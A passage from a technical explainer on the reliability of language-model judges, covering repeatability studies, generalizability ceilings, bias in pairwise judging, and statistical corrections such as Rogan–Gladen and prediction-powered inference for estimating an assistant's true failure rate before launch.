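Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before establishing that they are valid or consistent. Most of the early support came from correlations with human ratings, which Chehbouni and colleagues also question. One example is SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. Three later studies used the set to test judges. Only one gave the judge the original definition of fluency, while another used a new definition and the third gave none. The original raters scored five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas the judges scored them singly or in pairs, some on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A high correlation under those conditions doesn't show that the judge and the people were measuring the same thing.

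There is also substantial evidence that AI judges can be accurate. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews studies of judges in subjective domains and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual raters did. The best current judges do better still on tasks with objective answers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of JudgeBench's labels, with a kappa of 0.88. Tighidet and colleagues' judge made no errors on a narrow question when it was given a reference answer.

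Other studies found that judges were consistent without matching people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.41) much more than three human annotators did (0.09 to 0.14), but their ratings didn't track the human consensus. The gap in alphas somewhat overstates the judges' advantage, because nearly all the human ratings were at the top of the scale, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had a stronger human reference. Nine people who couldn't see the judges' scores rated 300 short answers, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Two judges gave identical scores three times in a row on 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their correlations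 with the human average were only 0.28 and 0.34. Both were small models that run on a personal computer, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Judges do well when the question is narrow and the answer checkable, and worse when the question calls for a specialist's judgment or the outputs look unfamiliar. The claim that judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other is also less reassuring for a company counting rare failures. When failures are rare, two human raters who each miss half of them will still agree on almost every conversation, and a judge that also misses half can match that level of agreement.

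## Testing whether the judge gives the same reading twice

The support assistant's judge evaluated each of the 500 calibration conversations once. Its 85% sensitivity and 3% false-alarm rate come from that single pass, and a second pass or a different judge would probably give somewhat different figures. Manufacturers check a gauge for this kind of variation with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several operators measure the same parts repeatedly.

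The company can run the same kind of study on its judge without any expert labels. Several judges grade the same transcripts several times, with the transcripts serving as the parts and the judges as the operators. The company has to reuse the transcripts because rerunning the assistant each time would mix changes in its replies with changes in the verdicts. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, assesses each judge's stability separately from the agreement between judges, whereas a gauge study measures both at once.

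### Where the variation in a score comes from

Suppose two versions of the assistant, A and B, each handle a refund request and a billing dispute. Two judges then score all four transcripts twice, from 0 to 10:

| Version | Conversation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund | 9, 9 | 5, 5 |
| A | Billing dispute | 4, 6 | 3, 3 |
| B | Refund | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| B | Billing dispute | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

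These 16 scores vary for several reasons:

| Component | How it appears in the scores |
|---|---|
| System | A averages 5.5 and B averages 4.5 |
| Item | The refund averages 6 and the billing dispute averages 4 |
| Judge | Judge 1 averages 5.5 and Judge 2 averages 4.5 |
| System by item | A leads B by 2 points on the refund and ties on the billing dispute |
| System by judge | Judge 1 puts A ahead by 3 points, Judge 2 puts B ahead by 1 |
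| Item by judge | Judge 1 scores the refund 3 points above the dispute, Judge 2 only 1 point |
| System by item by judge | None here, because Judge 1 favors A by 4 points more than Judge 2 does on both conversations |
| Repeat noise | Judge 1 gave A's billing dispute a 4 and then a 6 |

The company wants to measure the system component. The system-by-judge component reflects the judges' disagreement about which version is better, perhaps because Judge 1 scores A's style more favorably. This is easy to confuse with leniency, but a lenient judge raises both versions' scores.

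A real study uses many more systems, conversations and judges, and the analyst estimates a variance for each component using generalizability theory, which researchers developed for educational tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that the repeats matter because, if each judge scores each transcript only once, the analyst can't tell a lasting quirk (a judge that always marks down one particular transcript) from a chance fluctuation.

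The item, judge and item-by-judge components don't affect the difference between A's and B's scores, because a hard conversation or a harsh judge lowers both equally. They can affect the launch decision, which compares one version's failure rate with a fixed limit of 2.5%. Two judges could rank every version in the same order and still disagree about whether a version exceeds that limit.

### The single-judge ceiling

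For comparisons between systems, the remaining components make up the error. Write S for the system variance, SI for system by item, SJ for system by judge, SIJ for the three-way interaction and E for repeat noise. If the evaluator averages over a number of items, judges and repeats, then

error variance = SI / items + SJ / judges + SIJ / (items × judges) + E / (items × judges × repeats)

consistency = S / (S + error variance).

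Consistency on this scale runs from 0 to 1, and measurement texts call it the generalizability coefficient. Now set the number of judges to one and let the number of items grow without limit. The terms with SI, SIJ and E shrink to nothing, but SJ stays at its full size because items don't appear beneath it. So with one judge,

highest possible consistency = S / (S + SJ).

If the company in the small example graded ten thousand conversations with Judge 1 alone, it would learn very precisely how much Judge 1 prefers A but nothing about Judge 2's preference for B.

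Anand (2026) acknowledges in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the algebra is standard. The September preprint adds measurements of the ceiling on benchmarks that researchers use. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments by having nine judges score each system's answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The main comparison covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set Anand built to separate strong systems from weak ones.

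On MT-Bench, the ceiling across all nine judges was 0.600, well below the 0.8 that evaluators conventionally ask for. These are the consistency figures for several designs, with one run of each judge. Anand reports the first and fourth rows, and the others are calculations from the variances in the preprint:

| Judges | MT-Bench questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 80 (the full benchmark) | 0.54 |
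| 1 | 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 0.82 |

Adding a second judge on 30 questions helps as much as raising the number of questions to about 700. Anand concludes that evaluators should add judges before questions, but the last row shows that adding judges also has a limited benefit. With 30 questions, the SI term stays the same size however many judges the evaluator adds. Twenty-five judges on 30 questions do no better than five judges on 80, and they use nearly twice as many calls. When the number of calls per system rises from 120 to 360, the best allocation calculated in the preprint goes from 30 questions and four judges to 60 questions and six judges.

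By that calculation, repeats are never the best way to reduce error, because adding a new question or a new judge averages out repeat noise just as well and also reduces other errors. Evaluators therefore need repeats only to measure the noise.

### Which judges count

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the evaluator would be willing to use. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of one of the others that Anand reached through a different provider. Without those three, the figures rise:

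| Questions from | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |

Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones, since nobody would choose to use the other three. With those six, reaching 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench questions takes five judges instead of 25. The duplicate disagreed with its original at most 5% as much as two different current models disagreed with each other, so calling one model through several providers doesn't produce a panel.

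The instructions also matter. Anand's main study used one general rubric for everything. When eight of the judges instead used MT-Bench's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798. (This matches the six-judge figure by coincidence.) The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to three, so changing the instructions reduced it more than any plausible increase in questions could have.

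The results come from one author's unreviewed preprint, and the data are available only on request. The six current judges come from two model families. The 95% interval for MT-Bench's six-judge ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the claim that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 there is weaker than the preprint suggests. The ceiling also depends on how different the systems are. Some of the variation among Anand's 42 systems came from giving the same model different prompts. When Anand counted only differences between models, MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. These limits don't affect the algebra, but a company can't apply the preprint's 0.6 or 0.8 to its own judge.

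Replacing the judges with people wouldn't necessarily help. On an older set of summaries with human scores, Anand divided how much raters disagreed about the systems by how much the systems really differed. The ratio was 0.34 for experts and between 0.07 and 0.13 for language models. That implies a single-rater ceiling of about 0.75 for an expert and about 0.9 for a model, though Anand warns that this one dated task may make the models look better than they are.

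### Asking which answer is better

When judges score answers one at a time, they can easily disagree about what deserves a 3 and what deserves a 4. Anand also ran a pairwise version, in which four judges chose between each system's answer and one from a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. The final analysis covered only 11 systems, including some from 2023 that were easy to tell apart, but the ceiling stayed above 0.95 without the 2023 models.

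The judges also shared a position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. An evaluator who measured one system with its answers first and an equally good system with its answers second would typically find a gap larger than 7.0 points, the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Putting every system in the same position doesn't fully solve the problem, because the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them. The evaluator still needs to average over both orders.

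Pairwise judging suits a company choosing between two versions of its assistant, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. Version A can beat version B in most comparisons and still give customers wrong refund advice.

### Sending the same request again

A gauge study done in one afternoon can't show whether the judge will give the same readings next week. Zhu and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem while preparing a different study, and they report it in a September preprint, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to know whether a model could read part of a worked arithmetic solution and tell whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered the tests that this observer model had to pass, fixing the measures and pass marks in advance. Two successive designs failed, and they never ran the planned study.

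The evidence for the two decisive failures comes from 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests. The 52,988 request attempts in the log are the volume of work audited, not a sample size.

In the first test, the observer estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct, twice in the same session. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.400, below the required 0.90. The probabilities themselves changed by a median of only 0.0067, within the 0.03 that the plan allowed. The rankings differed so much because the solutions were almost tied. In the typical group, the closest two probabilities differed by about 0.0000000003, so a tiny change could swap their order.

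Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task design caused this instability. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, which left almost nothing to rank. They accept that a judge could be much more stable when comparing clearly different candidates. More sampling would not have been enough to pass the test, since a design with 748,000 calls failed in all 500 of their simulations. The 0.400 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary judging, but better evidence that a team should measure how much its candidates differ before setting a pass mark for ranking them.

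In the second test, a judge ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests, then received byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later. It returned the same full ranking for 78 of them, short of the required 99. The provider's records showed no change in the model name or any other recorded detail.

Most of the changes were small, and many may again have involved near-ties. The judge kept the same candidate in first place 95 times out of 100 and preserved 98.6% of the orderings between pairs of candidates. The same data could support calling the judge unstable or almost perfectly stable. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the full ranking in advance, so they couldn't choose the more favorable figure afterward. A team should pick the measure that matches its decision. The support assistant's company needs to know how often a verdict changes between failure and acceptable, not whether two acceptable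 conversations swap places.

Zhu and Zhang originally called the second result overnight drift. They then sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days and found the judge about as consistent between days as within a day. Median agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, and a second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Models from four providers were all inconsistent within a day, with median agreement between 74% and 88%.

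One known cause is that providers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch slightly alters the model's arithmetic, and even a tiny difference can change a close decision. Zhu and Zhang tested a model on self-hosted equipment with software designed to prevent this. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8% of the time under heavy load. Load can therefore produce instability of the size they saw on commercial services, but the test doesn't prove that load was the cause there.

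To detect drift, a company therefore needs to know how much its judge varies when nothing has changed. Suppose the support assistant's judge regrades the 500 calibration conversations an hour later and changes 10 verdicts. If a regrade next month changes 12, there is no sign of drift. If it changes 40, and 35 of those go from failure to acceptable, the judge has almost certainly become more lenient. The company already has expert labels for these conversations, so it can calculate the new sensitivity and false-alarm rate immediately.

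### When consistency figures mislead

Caching can make a judge look perfectly consistent. This happened by accident in Anand's study, where the service that carried requests to the judges stored each reply and returned the stored copy when the same request arrived again. In 99.8% of the cells with repeats, the supposed repeats were at first identical copies, so repeat noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed because the copies had the same response identifier. Evaluators should log these identifiers so that they can tell stored copies from new replies.

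Some consistency figures don't need repeats at all, which makes them tempting. KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing, measures whether the parts of a test rise and fall together. If a judge checks each answer for ten required points and gives a yes or no for each,

KR-20 = (10/9) × (1 − sum of the ten points' variances / variance of the total scores).

Suppose each of the ten points appears in half of the answers, independently of the others. Each point then has a variance of 0.25, so the sum is 2.5. The variance of the totals is also 2.5, which makes KR-20 zero even if the judge gets every verdict right. If a judge instead tosses one coin for each answer and gives all ten points the same verdict, every total is either 0 or 10. The variance of the totals is then 25, and KR-20 is 1, the highest possible score, even though the verdicts don't depend on what the answers contain.

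Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a milder version of this with a real judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point lists. It gave 180 usable replies, and 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a reader who took 0.52 as a measure of the judge would rate a scorer that never errs just as poorly.

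In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended mostly on how much the answers varied in quality. With the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, it rose from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with a 20% error rate got a slightly higher KR-20 on varied answers (0.457) than a judge with a 10% error rate got on less varied ones (0.451).

Repeated mistakes can even raise the coefficient. The real judge's errors tended to fall in the same answers, and if they had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Zhu tested only one judge on 13 questions, but the point about the formula doesn't depend on the sample. A team with reference labels can calculate any such coefficient on both the labels and the judge's verdicts, and should be suspicious if the two values match. Error rates for each line of the checklist are more useful because they show which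 lines to rewrite. Five of Zhu's 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

The coefficient from a full gauge study is less likely to mislead, but it still measures only agreement. On the set of summaries with expert scores, Anand expanded the design from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items, and consistency rose from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710, and didn't improve over the last four designs. Averaging more judges removes their individual errors but leaves any they share.

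A single judge can also make the same mistake every time. In one of Zhu and Zhang's replay experiments, a DeepSeek model's most consistent behavior was to answer one request in the wrong format. All ten replies were invalid and identical to the byte.

### What item response theory adds

A gauge study can show that scores change when the evaluator rewords the judge's prompt, but it doesn't say how the judge changed. It may have become stricter, or it may have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Item response theory, which testing organizations use to analyze exam questions, can separate these possibilities. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat the outputs as students and four wordings of the judge's prompt as exam questions. The wordings are the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line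 breaks and one with a few synonyms. For each wording, the model is

probability of a score of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).

θ is the quality of the output as the judge's scores reflect it. The threshold β is the quality at which the judge gives a score of k or higher half the time, so a stricter wording has a higher β. The slope α is how sharply the judge separates outputs on either side of the threshold. For an output one unit above the threshold, a judge with a slope of 2 gives k or higher 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. Each wording has its own slope and thresholds, but each output has the same quality under every wording.

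Choi and colleagues reduce the results to two figures. The first is how much the judge's precision varies between wordings of the prompt, which they want to be at most 0.10. The second is the share of variance in estimated quality that comes from differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates, which they want to be at least 0.7. None of the seven judges they tested met both standards on every task. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded images, the second figure was above 0.9 but the first was 1.0 or more. It separated the images well under any one wording, but its precision changed greatly between wordings. An evaluator with this result could revise the prompt before looking for another model. In a follow-up on dialogue tasks, more detailed instructions often made judges less sensitive to wording.

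The first figure is low whenever a judge's precision is the same under every wording, even if that precision is poor. When judging whether dialogue replies were understandable, Qwen3-30B had an excellent 0.03 on the first figure but only 0.53 on the second.

Choi and colleagues treat a value below 0.7 on the second figure as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this figure, like KR-20, depends on how much the outputs vary. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability, which would make sense if nearly all the replies were easy to understand and so differed little in that respect.

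Neither figure uses human labels, because the estimate of quality comes from the judge's own scores. Choi and colleagues compare judges with people only in a later step. A judge can therefore meet both standards even if it mistakes polite replies for correct ones under every wording of its prompt.

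## Correcting the failure rate and its interval

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still raise false alarms. But if it raises them at a steady rate, the company can estimate that rate and remove its effect. The observation equation gives the flagged rate that a true failure rate should produce, and solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

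This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. The subtraction removes the flags that the judge would raise even if the assistant never failed. The division by Youden's J scales up what is left, because each real failure adds less than one flag on average. For the support assistant,

true rate = (0.040 − 0.030) / 0.82 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

This estimate implies that the 10,000 conversations contain about 122 failures, that the judge caught about 104 of them, and that its other 296 flags were false alarms. The assistant appears to fail less than half as often as the launch rule allows. But the estimate depends on how many acceptable calibration conversations the judge wrongly flagged. It flagged nine, and the estimate would be 2.4% if it had flagged six and zero if it had flagged 12.

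### Where the uncertainty comes from

Errors in the formula's three estimated quantities affect the corrected rate by different amounts. A flagged rate that is one percentage point too high makes the corrected rate 1.22 points too high (1/J). A false-alarm rate that is one point too high makes it about 1.20 points too low ((1 − true rate)/J). A sensitivity that is one point too high makes it only about 0.015 points too low (true rate/J), because there are so few failures for the judge to miss.

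Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of the quantity concerned and adding the results gives the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² S(1 − S)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the flagged rate among n test conversations, θ the corrected rate, F the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ acceptable conversations, and S the sensitivity measured on m₁ failures. The terms in the square brackets are very unequal:

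| Source of uncertainty | Size of the term (millionths) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test conversations | 3.8 | 3.9% |
| 300 acceptable calibration conversations | 94.6 | 96.0% |
| 200 calibration failures | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The standard error is 1.2 points, so the approximate 95% interval is 1.2% plus or minus 2.4 points. A failure rate can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. It includes both zero and the launch limit, whereas the uncorrected interval of 3.6% to 4.4% looked precise and excluded the limit. Testing a million conversations instead of 10,000 would only reduce the margin of error from 2.37 points to 2.33.

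The formula treats the estimates as normally distributed, which is doubtful for a rate based on nine events. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each calibration group and slightly shifts the interval's center. Here, the adjusted interval is 0 to 3.3%. In their simulations of a judge that was right on 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates they tried. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The simulated judge made far more than nine errors in a calibration set, so the result is only moderately reassuring for a judge with very few false alarms.

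Evaluators can also get an interval by resampling. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments by different reviewers of a paper as similar or dissimilar. It had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a calibration set. The study recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time redrawing the 82 papers and the calibration counts at random, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Redrawing whole papers accounts for the similarity between pairs from the same paper. A company could redraw whole outages or customers for the same reason.

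The table also shows that the company spent its labels badly. It labeled 200 failures to reduce a term that contributes 0.1% of the variance. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, which in terms of failures is

acceptable items / failures ≈ (1/flagged rate − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate).

For the support assistant this is 24 × √(0.03/0.15), or about 11, so 500 labels would consist of about 457 acceptable conversations and 43 failures. The interval would then be 1.9 points on either side instead of 2.4. Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten items of each kind. The rule is approximate because it uses the flagged rate in place of the true one. Minimizing the variance exactly would hardly narrow the interval further, and it would leave only 13 failures, too few to reveal that the judge misses,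 say, billing disputes.

### Testing against the launch limit

The company needs to decide whether to launch, as well as an interval for the failure rate. Feng and colleagues turn the launch rule into a hypothesis test, which starts from the assumption that the assistant's true failure rate is at or above the limit. The assistant can launch only if its flagged rate is so low that an assistant exactly at the limit would have a rate that low or lower no more than 5% of the time.

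First they translate the limit into flags with the observation equation, which puts an assistant exactly at the limit at 5.05%. They then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the flagged rate and in both of the judge's error rates:

critical rate = a − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n + L² S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − L)² F(1 − F)/m₀],

where L is the limit of 2.5% and a is the 5.05%. The square root is 0.99 points, so the margin is 1.6 points and the critical flagged rate is about 3.4%. The assistant's 4.0% is above this, so it doesn't pass. To pass with this calibration set, it would need a corrected failure rate of about 0.5% or less.

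A larger calibration set shrinks the margin. These are the critical rates if the judge's false-alarm rate stays at 3%:

| Acceptable calibration conversations | Critical flagged rate | Does 4.0% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.4% | No |
| About 780 | 4.0% | Borderline |
| 3,000 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Both error rates known exactly | 4.7% | Yes |

With 3,000 acceptable conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.1%. The same assistant, with the same flags, would then pass the test it had failed, because the company had measured its judge's error rate more precisely.

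In their abstract, Feng and colleagues claim "finite-sample" control of the risk of passing an unsafe system, but their theorem is weaker. It bounds that risk at 5% plus a remainder of unstated size that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for rare failures or very small calibration sets. In this example the approximation is conservative, because an assistant exactly at the limit would pass about 2.5% of the time if the judge's true error rates are the measured ones.

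A bigger problem is that experts might do better without the judge. Feng and colleagues compare their test with one that ignores the judge and counts failures in the labeled set, assuming that the set is a random sample. The judge improves the chance of passing a good system only if

J² > [L² S(1 − S)/θ + (1 − L)² F(1 − F)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

If the assistant's true rate is 1.2%, the left side is 0.67 and the right side is about 2.9, so counting is clearly better. If the experts had labeled 500 random conversations, the assistant would pass with six or fewer failures, which would happen about 60% of the time at a true rate of 1.2%. With the company's judge and its existing mix of 200 failures and 300 acceptable conversations, it would pass less than a quarter of the time. The 3,200 labels needed for the larger calibration set in the table would also be better used on random conversations.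 If experts found failures in 1.2% of those, the interval would be about 0.8% to 1.6% without a judge. A random sample of 500 has too few failures to measure the judge's sensitivity well, but it is a better way to answer the launch question.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, assuming an unlimited test set and a judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats counting only when the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%. At a failure rate of 2.5%, the judge would have to be right about 97.7% of the time for the correction to beat counting. Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies fit this pattern. Their test did considerably better than counting when the judge was capable, but often did worse when it wasn't.

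### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. If the labeled conversations are a random sample, they also contain direct evidence about the failure rate, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses it. PPI estimates the judge's overall bias on the labeled sample and subtracts it from the flagged rate:

PPI estimate = test flagged rate − (flagged rate in the labeled sample − failure rate in the labeled sample).

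Suppose experts label 500 random conversations and find 6 failures (1.2%), while the judge flags 24 of the 500 (4.8%). The judge's rate is 3.6 points too high on this sample, so the company subtracts 3.6 points from the judge's 4.0% rate in the full test and estimates a failure rate of 0.4%. PPI doesn't require separating the judge's false alarms from its missed failures.

The tuned form, PPI++, starts from the experts' count and uses the judge to adjust it:

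PPI++ estimate = failure rate in the labeled sample + λ × (test flagged rate − flagged rate in the labeled sample).

The judge flagged 4.8% of the labeled sample but only 4.0% of the full test, so the sample probably contains slightly more than its share of failures, and the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets the size of the correction. With λ at 0, the estimate is the share of the sample that the experts labeled as failures, and with λ at 1 the formula becomes ordinary PPI. The best λ is close to the failure rate among flagged conversations minus the rate among accepted ones. For the support assistant, those rates are about 26% and 0.2%, which gives a λ of about 0.245 after a small allowance for the size of the labeled sample. The corrected estimate is 1.2% + 0.245 × (4.0% − 4.8%), or 1.0%.

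*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives variances for these methods. If the true failure rate is 1.2% and experts label 500 random conversations, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Method | Points on either side |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 |
| PPI | 1.6 |
| Counting the experts' failures | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 |

These widths are rough because the sample has only about six failures. Rogan–Gladen and PPI both give wider intervals than ignoring the judge, because they include all the noise from the judge's false alarms, which outnumber the failures. PPI++ can't do worse than counting when λ is well chosen, because λ can be set near zero, but here it narrows the interval by only about a tenth.

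### What each method assumes about the labeled set

PPI++ wins that comparison because the labeled conversations are a random sample. The company's actual calibration set is 40% failures. Lee and colleagues list five estimators with the assumption behind each, and applying all five to the actual set shows how much the assumptions matter:

| Estimator | What must be the same in the test and calibration sets | Estimate for the support assistant |
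|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel | 4.0% |
| Failure rate in the calibration set | The true failure rate | 40.0% |
| PPI | The judge's overall bias | 8.2% |
| Conditional calibration | How often flagged and accepted items are failures | 12.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | 1.2% |

The PPI figure is so high because the judge flagged only 179 of the 500 calibration conversations, while 200 were failures. The judge therefore seems to flag too few conversations, so PPI adds 4.2 points. Conditional calibration assumes that 9.3% of accepted conversations are failures, which is true only in a set enriched with failures. A company that recorded each conversation's chance of selection can correct both estimates by weighting. Without weights, only Rogan–Gladen allows the share of failures to differ between the calibration and test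 sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the test set and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set.

The ranking is different with a random calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that PPI++ reaches the best precision possible for yes-or-no verdicts. In its simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

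The paper also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Three sets of 414 to 494 votes compared Claude Opus 4 with another model, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. The paper repeated the split 1,000 times. These are the results for nominal 90% intervals, on a scale where a win rate runs from 0 to 1:

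| Method | Share of intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | About 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that nearly always spans most of the possible range is correct but useless. However, the PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks, because the hundreds of additional judge verdicts did not narrow the interval. The labeled samples contained about 41 to 49 human votes, which alone give an ordinary 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

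Rogan–Gladen did better in Lee and colleagues' own Chatbot Arena test. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for six older models, and averaged 0.18 to 0.27 in width. The two results are compatible because interval width depends heavily on the judge and the number of labels, and the judges in the other test were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

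Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a simple guide to whether PPI is worth using. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels should be at least 0.4, and below 0.2 the judge is too poor to use. The support assistant's judge has a squared correlation of 0.70 on the enriched calibration set but only 0.21 on the full batch, where failures are rare. The company would badly overestimate the judge's value for PPI if it calculated the correlation on the calibration set.

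Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores. In simulations, false positives were often most likely when the judge and the humans were in "almost perfect" agreement on numerical scores. One plausible reason is that a small bias looks like a clear effect when the judge's scores have little noise. Arawjo's software uses PPI to correct nine common tests, and it does not report results based on fewer than 15 human labels.

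### When the correction breaks down

Every version of the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so it magnifies errors when the judge is weak. A one-point error in the false-alarm rate moves the support assistant's corrected rate by 1.2 points. The same error would move the result by nearly five points for a judge with a J of 0.21, like the lenient one that accepted 96% of valid programming feedback and caught a quarter of the invalid. Fiedler notes that veterinary researchers had shown by 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. PPI++ is less affected by a weak judge because λ approaches zero as J does, which leaves an estimate based on the experts' count.

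Very small calibration groups cause similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommendation systems suggest items that aren't in a catalog. For its movie catalog, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main results.

An impossible value can also mean that the error rates were measured on data too different from the data being corrected. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured several judges' error rates on a full set of comparisons and used them to correct scores on easier subsets. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was above 100%. More labels would only have narrowed the intervals around impossible values. The judges' ranking stayed largely the same,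 so a reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

Most mismatches are less obvious. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 2% on the test conversations instead of 3%, the support assistant's true rate is 2.4%, but the formula still returns a believable 1.2%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately and got an interval for their difference from −14.6 to +19.7 points. It notes that a larger calibration sample would narrow this interval but wouldn't test the assumption that error rates from the 288 audited items apply to the 300 target items. As one remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long conversations, correcting each group, and then averaging. This handles the differences the company knows about but leaves fewer labels per group.

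The calibration items and the test items must also be the same kind of unit. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of distinct defect patterns that their judge caught, about one in five, but their gate counted conversational turns. They applied the formula anyway as an illustration and concluded that the true defect rate might be three to six times the reported one, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a measured coefficient. For the batch in which the gate flagged nothing, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

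### One calibration set for two systems

If a judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same for every system, a company using Rogan–Gladen can measure them once and reuse them for each new version of its assistant, whereas PPI++ generally needs new labels for each system. But Fiedler shows that this reuse can give a wrong answer with great confidence.

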